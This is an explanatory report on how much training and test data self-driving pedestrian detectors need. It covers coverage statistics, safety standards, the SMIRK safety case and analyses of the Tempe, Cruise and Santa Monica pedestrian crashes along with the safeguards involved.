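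A generator tends to reproduce the proportions of its training data. If 0.05% of the pedestrians in its training videos use wheelchairs, a million generated pedestrians will include about 500 wheelchair users. A developer can request more wheelchair users, but the generator can only vary what it has learned. If it was trained on a dozen wheelchair users, most of them on sunny sidewalks, it may well produce thousands of people who resemble those twelve. If it has learned little about wheelchairs at night, it may draw them wrongly or replace them with something more common.

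Waymo's answer is to train on more than driving data. A spokeswoman said in TTNews (2026), a trucking publication, that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo credits Genie 3's training on a very large and varied set of videos for its ability to simulate situations that the fleet has never encountered. This training should help it simulate elephants, and probably wheelchairs. But videos made for the public also show some things more often than others, and they are unlikely to include many wheelchair users half hidden behind a van, filmed from the height of a car's sensors.

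Labeling video from a world model is another difficulty. A conventional simulator places each person in the scene, so their positions are available as labels. A world model may not record where people are in the images it generates. If the developer labels the video with the existing detector, the labels will omit the people that detector cannot recognize, which is the gap the new data was meant to fill. Human annotators can label the video instead, at the usual cost, or the developer can specify in advance where each person should appear and check that the video matches.

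The realism of generated images is also weak evidence that training on them has improved a detector. To measure the effect on detecting wheelchair users, for example, a developer has to train one detector with the generated images and one without, then compare how often each misses real wheelchair users who appear in neither training set.

### School buses in Austin

More examples are not always enough. Wired reported that a school district in Austin, Texas, tried in vain to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Drivers there must stop when a bus is loading or unloading students, which it signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side.

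According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it had identified a software issue that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said the cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. In December it agreed to a recall, the formal procedure for correcting a safety defect, but declined to suspend service in school districts.

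The violations continued after the update and the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that passed a bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12. By mid-January, the school district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The count does not refute Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which depends on how many stopped buses the cars met and how often people pass them.

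Several different faults could produce the same violation, and they need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the bus | More labeled images of school buses |
| It finds the bus but misses the lights or the stop arm | More labeled sequences of lights and arms, from all angles |
| It finds all of these, but the planner decides to drive on | Examples of cars that wait until the arm folds in, or a written rule |

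A car that slows or stops for a school bus has probably detected it, so Waymo's description makes a failure to detect the bus less likely. The car could still have missed the bus's stop signal or responded to it incorrectly. The lights flash, so they may appear dark in a single frame, and another vehicle can hide the stop arm. A planner might also treat the arm like an ordinary stop sign and continue after a brief stop. Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign presents the same problem, because the car has to wait until the signal changes.

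The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) offers another explanation, which concerns the cars' decisions. Waymo has been trying to make its cars drive more assertively, and they may have picked up some dangerous human habits as a result. If so, more pictures of school buses would help little, and recordings of impatient human drivers could make the problem worse.

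Other experiments confirm that planners can fail even when they have accurate information about their surroundings. Ghosh and colleagues gave five planners the correct position of every object in their work zones. The best scored about 60 out of 100, and the three that relied on learning alone scored 40 or less. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested models that describe a driving action before they plan a path. On test scenarios from a collection of 1,000 unusual recordings, the described and planned actions disagreed in 50% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the described action was usually better.

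Wagner and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in self-driving has long been decisions in rare situations, not perception. That may be true when a robotaxi with many sensors has a bright yellow bus in front of it. It is harder to accept when the car has to detect children, because all eight camera detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children more often than adults.

Waymo could use its own logs to tell whether perception or planning failed. If the car's object list includes a school bus's extended stop arm when the car drives on, the planner is at fault. Engineers could then add a rule that holds the car until the arm folds in, without collecting more images. If the arm is missing from the list, that rule would never take effect, and the company would need better recordings of stop arms.

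## How to judge whether there are enough examples

A company with 500 examples of wheelchair users in its training set needs three separate tests to decide whether to look for more. The first checks whether the network has enough examples to learn from, the second whether the test set has enough to show how often the network still fails, and the third whether both sets lack a whole condition, such as wheelchair users at night.

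### Enough to learn from

To find out whether more examples would help, a developer can run the experiment suggested above for children, this time with growing numbers of wheelchair users, and plot the miss rate. The resulting learning curve often follows a rough rule:

miss rate = *a* + *b* × *n*^(−*c*)

Here *n* is the number of wheelchair users in the training set, *a* is a floor that the miss rate approaches, and *b* and *c* describe how quickly it falls. The following figures are invented, with a floor of 10%.

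| Wheelchair users in the training set | Miss rate | Improvement from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | |
| 400 | 25% | 15 points |
| 1,600 | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| 6,400 | 13.8% | 3.8 points |
| 25,600 | 11.9% | 1.9 points |

If the company has only 100 wheelchair users in its training data, it should look for more. Once it has 6,400, finding another 19,200 would lower the miss rate by less than 2 percentage points, and no number of additional examples would bring it below 10%.

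A flat curve shows that more examples of the same sort will do little for this network, but not whether the remaining miss rate is acceptable or what causes it. The network may be too small, the figures may be too faint, or the new examples may repeat the old ones. If the company counts frames instead of people, its curve will flatten as it adds more pictures of the same 12 wheelchair users. If it recorded everyone at noon, adding 200 people filmed at night might still lower the miss rate considerably. To investigate, a developer can train a larger network on the same data or draw separate curves for day and night.

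The curve also depends on the test set. If the training and test sets both lack wheelchair users at night, the curve may level off at a very low miss rate and look like a success. With only 100 wheelchair users in the test set, a miss rate near 17% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so sampling error could easily hide the drop from 17.5% to 13.8% in the table.

### Enough to measure with

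Suppose a detector finds every wheelchair user in its test set. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding all of *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of examples that supports a miss rate below *p* with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a perception system's miss rate is below 1%, it must be tested on 299 examples without a miss. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The number required is about three divided by the miss rate, and it rises with each miss. The same rule gives the number of crash-free miles needed to show that a crash rate is below a given level.

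| Misses in the test | Examples needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The developer has to set the size of the test beforehand, because someone who keeps adding examples and stops as soon as the result looks good enough will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time. Training on the one person the detector missed and then repeating the test doesn't help either, because the network may have learned only that person. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives this reason for hiding the final test data from the developers. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

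The calculation assumes independent examples, and frames of one person are not independent. If a detector misses a wheelchair user in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next, nearly identical one. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of examples:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames per person, and *ρ* is the correlation between the detector's results in two frames of the same person. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the detector always finds a person in all frames or in none. With 30 frames of each of ten people and a *ρ* of 0.8, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 12 independent examples. Twelve independent examples without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 22%.

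Examples can be statistically dependent even when they show different people. If a company films 299 wheelchair users at the entrance of one clinic, the recordings share a background, a camera angle and perhaps a model of wheelchair.

Counting encounters is simpler than counting frames. For each person the car approaches, the tester checks whether the system reported them before the car had to brake, and records one result however many frames there are. This is also closer to what matters on the road, since a car can miss someone in a few frames and still brake in time. But collecting enough encounters takes a lot of driving. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a car meets a wheelchair user at night once every 10,000 miles, so 299 encounters take about 3 million miles and 2,995 take 30 million. If it must also be raining and the person must start from behind a parked car, 299 encounters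 take 3 billion miles. The company cannot also use these recordings for training.

### Enough of the world covered

A test with 299 wheelchair users may include none on a rainy night. Listing conditions and checking how many of them the test covers reveals such gaps.

Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For life-critical aviation software, they must show that the tests exercise its decisions and the conditions within them. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST and Virginia Tech explain that this approach doesn't work for neural networks, because even perfect code coverage reveals little about how a network responds to rare inputs. They instead measure which combinations of input conditions the data contains. They describe two failures that involved such combinations.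 A camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky, and sensors missed pedestrians and lane markings because of rain, the direction of the sun and the shifting angle of the car.

A small invented data set shows how the count works. It has four scenes, described by three conditions.

| Scene | Person | Light | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult on foot | Day | Clear |
| 2 | Adult on foot | Night | Half hidden |
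| 3 | Child | Day | Half hidden |
| 4 | Wheelchair user | Day | Clear |

Every value appears at least once, so a developer who checks the conditions one at a time will find nothing missing. Checking pairs of values reveals five gaps, including children at night and wheelchair users at night. Adding one scene of a child at night in clear view and another of a half-hidden wheelchair user at night fills all five.

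| | Possible | In the four scenes | In the six scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 7 | 7 (100%) | 7 (100%) |
| Pairs of values | 16 | 11 (69%) | 16 (100%) |
| Combinations of all three | 12 | 4 (33%) | 6 (50%) |

Covering every pair here takes at least six scenes, because three kinds of person and two kinds of light already make six pairs. The data set still lacks a half-hidden child at night, which combines three conditions.

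Developers often check coverage of pairs of conditions because the number of full combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 kinds of road sign that has to work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of concealment. That makes 16,856 combinations but only 1,107 pairs. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% in each combination separately would take about 5 million independent examples. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and they want developers to identify what is missing and explain why it doesn't matter.

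Coverage has two weaknesses even when the list of conditions is good. One blurred frame is enough to count a pair of conditions as covered, and every pair counts equally, although a half-hidden child is in more danger than an adult in clear view. The National Academies suggest a way to address the second weakness in data sets for comparing safety-critical systems. Each data set would divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk, harm multiplied by probability, below a limit across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs, so a system could not pass merely because half-hidden children were rare in one city's recordings.

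### What the list leaves out

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, argue that people choose which conditions to test according to how they see the world, while a network may divide it up differently. In their hypothetical example, the software has learned from an accidental correlation in its training set that a person's shirt color predicts whether the person will step into the street. The test plan for a child at a crosswalk may vary the child's size, the weather and the clutter in the scene. If nobody suspects that shirt color matters, the plan can cover every listed condition without testing shirt color.

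The same bias affects repairs. When a car fails to yield to a child in a red shirt, engineers may decide that the child was too small in the image, add images of small children to the training set and consider the problem solved. Koopman, Kane and Black therefore warn against safety arguments that rely on human explanations of why a test failed.

In *Object Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list objects a car may have to recognize, including draft animals, street dining, low-flying aircraft and downed power lines. They also list things that can cause false alarms, such as a bouncing drink can or a steel bridge joint. They end the post by asking readers whether anything is missing.

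The wording of its entries for people affects which gaps in the data a check would find. One entry covers people who may be unable to follow traffic rules, or exempt from them, such as children and people who are injured, disabled or drunk. This grouping is sensible for predicting behavior but poor for checking a detector's data. A company could tick off "disabled" with recordings of blind people walking with canes and still have no recordings of wheelchair users.

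Comparing independent lists gives some idea of how much they omit. Suppose an engineer lists 60 relevant conditions and a disability organization lists 40, and 30 appear on both. The estimated total is

60 × 40 / 30 = 80

The two lists together name 70 conditions, so about ten are probably missing. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applied it to the issues that separate reviewers found in the project's documents, to estimate how much work remained. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but two engineers from the same company will tend to forget the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Like the Good-Turing estimate, it gives only a number and does not identify what is missing.

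Developers can also look for the categories the network itself uses. The National Academies describe tools that show which parts of an image an output was based on, or which training examples influenced it. Such a tool might reveal that the network's prediction of a pedestrian's next step depends on the color of the pedestrian's shirt. Developers could then break the pattern by recording people who step into the road in shirts of every color. The report compares these tools to debuggers and notes that they take a lot of labor.

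A random sample can catch some problems that a company left off its list of conditions to test. Among 299 randomly chosen encounters, people will wear shirts of all common colors, whether or not anyone considered shirts important. If shirt color causes many errors, some will show up in the miss rate. But the company also needs the list, because a random sample contains few rare conditions and listing them is the only practical way to make sure they are tested.

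### What the safety standards require

The main safety standards require developers to justify their data, but they leave it to them to decide how much is enough.

UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets requirements for a safety case. According to the scope published by UL (2023), the safety case must address the effects of incomplete or biased data, including training data. The standard lists points to consider, called prompt elements, and design teams are expected to add to them. Developers may exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain (ODD), but they then have to argue that the exclusion is safe. If they exclude snow, for example, they still have to explain what the car does when it snows unexpectedly. By the same logic, a company could not avoid accounting for wheelchair users by leaving them out of the ODD, because they would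 still be on the street.

The required number of test examples depends on the acceptable miss rate, which depends on the acceptable risk. UL treats how much risk society should accept as a question for law, policy and ethics, so the standard has no basis for setting a universal number of examples.

ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise without a component failure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* summarizes a draft of the standard, under which developers test the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then estimate how likely the car is to meet an unknown one that leads to dangerous behavior. They may accept the remaining risk if it is small enough. They decide how to gather the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how to manage data sets from requirements through maintenance.

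AMLAS is free to read and more specific about data. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to write data requirements under four headings:

| Heading | What the developer must specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended use | Camera positions like those on the car |
| Completeness | Which conditions the data must include | Sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
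| Accuracy | How correct the labels must be | Where to mark a partly hidden pedestrian |
| Balance | How the examples must be distributed | Enough of both sexes in medical data |

The developer must also explain why these requirements are sufficient, check the data against them and justify any shortfall. None of the data requirements sets a minimum number of examples. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that recording a young child crossing in front of a fast car isn't feasible, and they accept a clear rationale in place of the missing data. They also allow simulated examples if the developer shows that the differences from reality don't matter. A data set can therefore comply without any real recordings of the most dangerous encounters, if the written justification is good enough.

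The National Academies concluded in 2025 that engineers still lack good tools for specifying what data they need and for collecting it. Their list of research gaps puts this one first. Mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly might one day reduce the need for test examples, but the methods they reviewed could handle only networks far smaller than modern perception models.

### How SMIRK's safety case handled the question

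The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator, follows AMLAS from start to finish. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* keeps the ODD as simple as possible, with a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The argument proceeds from the whole system to the data. SMIRK must brake if and only if the vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian. Its detector must therefore recognize pedestrians when radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The team derived measurable limits from this requirement, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters. It took another target, 93% accuracy within 80 meters, from an illustrative example in AMLAS, then checked that the figure suited SMIRK.

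Below these limits are 20 data requirements, none of which sets a number of examples. Earlier work had asked for "sufficient" data, and the team replaced that word to be more specific. The data must include all types of pedestrians in the ODD, all angles of view, and distances from 10 to 100 meters. It covers "all types" only because the term means the eight figures available in the simulator's catalog: six adults in ordinary clothes, a boy and a construction worker. None uses a wheelchair, and SMIRK is not designed for people who are sitting or lying on the road.

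The team ran each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. It then divided the figures among three sets so that those in the final test would be new to the network.

| Set | Figures |
|---|---|
| Development (training and validation) | Two men and a woman |
| Internal test | A man and a woman |
| Final verification | A woman, a boy and a construction worker |

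One requirement calls for a fair representation of ages. The only child in the data set, a boy, accounts for 12.5% of it. Whether that is balanced depends on the comparison, since children and young adults make up 12% of pedestrians killed in Swedish traffic, 27% of pedestrians in accidents, and 23% of the population. More importantly, the boy was in the verification set, so the network did not train on any children. The detector still found him in 99.4% of the images where he was within 80 meters, which is good evidence that it can generalize from adults to a child in front of an empty field, though a busy street would be a harder test.

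The verification set contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they show only three different pedestrian figures. If the images were independent, they could support the claim that the miss rate is far below 0.1%. Three independent people, even if the detector had recognized them every time, would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 63% for people not in the set. The evidence is better for distance and direction, which the team varied systematically.

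The detector alone missed 0.18% of the pedestrians within 50 meters. SMIRK also has a filter that rejects images unlike the training data, to keep the car from braking for traffic cones and other objects. With the filter, the share missed rose to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. The team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The average over the three figures hid a failure that is visible in the published counts for each figure. The filter caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 meters, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of the worker's images, which is more than the limit allows. The team had checked the limit for the boy, whom it considered the hardest case, but not for the worker. The filter had learned what was normal from two men and a woman in ordinary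 clothes, and it evidently treated the worker as something other than a person. This is the same kind of failure as in Koopman's example of people in yellow.

The team also tested the complete braking system. It listed six conditions with 2,430 possible combinations and used a program to choose 25 scenarios, claiming that they covered every pair of values from different conditions. Full coverage would take at least 30 scenarios, because there are six figures and five walking directions, and each scenario contains only one of those 30 pairs. The 25 scenarios include 21 of them, and in none does the boy walk straight toward the car. The claim was therefore wrong even for a list of only six conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. Outsiders can find errors like the missing pairs because the team published its scenarios and results, but they could not do so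 with most commercial systems.

### Training data in the UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. The forum added the same rules to two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement will recognize each other's approvals. The United States and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

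The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gives member countries six months to object, and officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible and that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles in service (UN News, 2026). These duties resemble those in UL 4600. They give an assessor grounds to ask how a manufacturer knows that its training set is adequate, but they don't set a numerical threshold for adequacy.

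Assessors may find it hard to judge whether there are enough examples. A proposal for a UN working group, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop systems with machine learning. However, a later UN paper, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, settles one point that Koopman and Wagner raised in 2016 by stating that retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to validate again.

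More specific rules are under discussion. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers also run an AI management system that covers data from collection onward. The proposal would regulate how companies work and avoid separate test procedures for AI products, so it probably wouldn't set a minimum number of examples either. Japan wants regulators to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace. The working group expects to submit final drafts of its next amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

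## Pedestrian crashes and the safeguards for gaps in training

A company can never be sure that its training set covers everyone its cars will encounter, so it also needs safeguards that work when the detector fails. Crashes in which a self-driving car hit a pedestrian show what these safeguards can and cannot do. Detailed timelines exist for two such crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, and a preliminary account exists for a third, in Santa Monica in January 2026.

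### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lights but no crosswalk at that point. The NTSB found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 meters away, and the software then kept changing how it classified her.

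| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's path |
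| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had detected her in plenty of time to stop, since firm braking from its earlier speed of 44 mph would have stopped it in about 28 meters.

The software lost that time because of several design rules. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions and could no longer detect that the object was moving. It treated anything labeled "other" as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It did not account for a pedestrian's intent to cross outside a crosswalk, although it could have predicted her path from her movement if the label had stayed "pedestrian".

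When the software finally placed her in the car's path, another rule delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it would sound an alert and slow gently instead of braking at full force. A further limit allowed its deceleration to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, even immediate braking under that limit would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, immediate braking would have lowered it to about 23 mph.

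The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The software's labels for the pedestrian may have been unstable because its training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles. But if the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted that she would enter the lane, however it labeled her. Uber could also have expected people to cross between intersections, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

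Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the woman. It also labeled her correctly from 88 meters away, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better rules and how much from better perception.

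### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 6 meters. She survived with severe injuries. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash for Cruise, which released the analysis (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with a law firm's investigation into a single timeline.

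The Cruise car's perception system worked well at first, tracking the woman for more than half a minute and labeling her correctly as she crossed the car's lane against the signal. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with its own car.

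The software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The software registered an unknown object and occupied space ahead, and it sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her.

The car's collision software then registered a side impact, because only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar and her last tracked position was wrong. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off with the woman underneath.

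Missing examples could explain why the software lost track of her, since few recordings are likely to show a person being thrown over a car, but they explain much less of the dragging. The dragging resulted from the wrong position, the map error and the rule about pulling over. Exponent found that losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference after the impact, because the rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

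Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have been early enough. That moment came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Koopman adds that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to react if something unexpected happened.

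### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had just gotten out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She hurried into the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

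Waymo said in a statement, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

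If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the child late because of the SUV, and more pictures of children in the training data would not have helped. The car's speed is a separate issue. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children around. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 meters earlier.

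A small difference in speed matters here because of how braking works:

(impact speed)² = (initial speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

If the car had been traveling at 15 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, and 15² is only 225. A planner could learn to slow down beside a line of cars outside a school if its training recordings include drivers doing so, or engineers could write a rule that makes it slow down there.

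### Other crashes in 2026

In three later crashes, as in San Francisco, a human driver hit someone near a driverless car. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which, by Waymo's account, a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into a Waymo. The same month in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stopped Waymo, according to the company's crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

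These accounts don't show that the Waymos' perception failed, and the car in Miami Beach could hardly have done more than stop. But the Dallas crash suggests that developers should plan for another vehicle throwing a person into their car's path. Cruise employees had used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether their car could have tracked the woman in San Francisco.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

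Lidar and radar can show that something is in the road even if the detector has no category for it. With lidar, software first removes the points on the road surface, then groups nearby points among those that remain. Each group marks occupied space, and the planner can brake for it or steer around it. These steps don't require training examples of wheelchair users. In Tempe, radar and lidar registered the woman more than five seconds before the impact, while she became visible in the car's forward video only about two seconds before.

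The software must compare an unclassified object's positions over time to predict where it is going, but Uber's rules prevented this. If a group of points moves 1.5 meters toward the lane in one second, it will probably cover the next 3 meters in about two seconds, whether it is a person or a rolling shopping cart. A correct label still improves the prediction, because a person can stop or turn back.

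Reacting to unidentified obstacles also causes false alarms, because steam and drifting plastic bags can reflect laser light. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At higher speeds, a car has to react to fainter, more distant objects, and unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous.

These sensors also have blind spots. A lidar on the roof has a poor view of the ground next to the bumper, where the woman in San Francisco was lying. Neither a camera nor a lidar could have detected the girl in Santa Monica through the SUV.

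### A separate checker

A company can add a simpler program that watches for imminent collisions and overrules the main system if necessary. A basic version calculates

time to collision = distance / closing speed

and brakes when the result falls below a limit. For an obstacle 24 meters ahead of a car traveling at 20 meters per second, the result is 1.2 seconds. Engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than a network with millions of parameters.

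Volvo's emergency brake could have served as this checker in Tempe, but Uber had set it to switch off during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber solved both problems after the crash and kept the Volvo system on.

Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was traveling. In a European track test, a Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. A British team then recreated the Tempe crash with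 a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have made the crash less severe, and may have prevented it.

A checker adds little if it fails in the same situations as the main system. Suppose the main system misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. But if darkness or an unusual outline makes the checker miss half the people the main system misses, both systems miss the same person once in 2,000 encounters, 50 times as often.

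Cruise's collision software took the woman's position from the same tracking that had already failed. A cruder monitor, which used no information about pedestrians, stopped the car only after it had dragged her for several seconds. Her body resisted the car's motion and made one wheel spin, and the car treated the mismatch between its wheels as a malfunction. Without that monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 30 meters.

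### Recognizing unfamiliar input

Another safeguard is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning ones unlike those in the training set, and have the car respond cautiously. One common approach compares the network's internal features for a new frame with those for the training frames. For a single feature *x*, the comparison could be

distance = |*x* − training average| / training standard deviation

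Real systems use hundreds of features at once. The measured distance also depends on which training examples a new one is compared with. In Koopman's example, a damp road falls between clusters of dry and wet ones. Suppose the dry roads center on 0 and the wet roads on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of all the examples is 5. A damp road at 5 is at distance zero from that average, so it looks normal, but it is five standard deviations from the nearest cluster.

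False alarms are a problem here as well. Suppose a car meets 100,000 ordinary situations for every dangerous unfamiliar one. A detector that flags 95% of the unfamiliar situations and 1% of the ordinary ones will produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The car cannot stop for every alarm, but it could slow down a little or leave more room. In Tempe, the unstable label could have served as a warning several seconds before the impact.

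The method also misses situations in which every object is familiar, such as a worker holding a stop sign. And the car can respond wrongly to an unfamiliar input. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, discarded detections that looked unlike its training data, including many of the construction worker. Keeping the worker as an unnamed obstacle would have been safer. Koopman wrote in 2026 that getting a robotaxi to recognize when it needs help is far from solved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases.

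### Remote assistants

Robotaxi companies employ people who can help a car over a data link. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car while the car continues to drive itself. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to move to the curb. Koopman objects that company executives make this sound like optional advice. A car may query an assistant about whether a traffic light is red, for example, and a wrong answer could send the car into cross traffic.

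He argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions:

1. The car has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve it.
4. The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car may have no way to catch them.

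In the San Francisco crash, the first condition was not met because the car moved off without waiting for an assistant. Staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. The second condition may not have been met either, because the first video clip staff received covered only three seconds around the collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving again.

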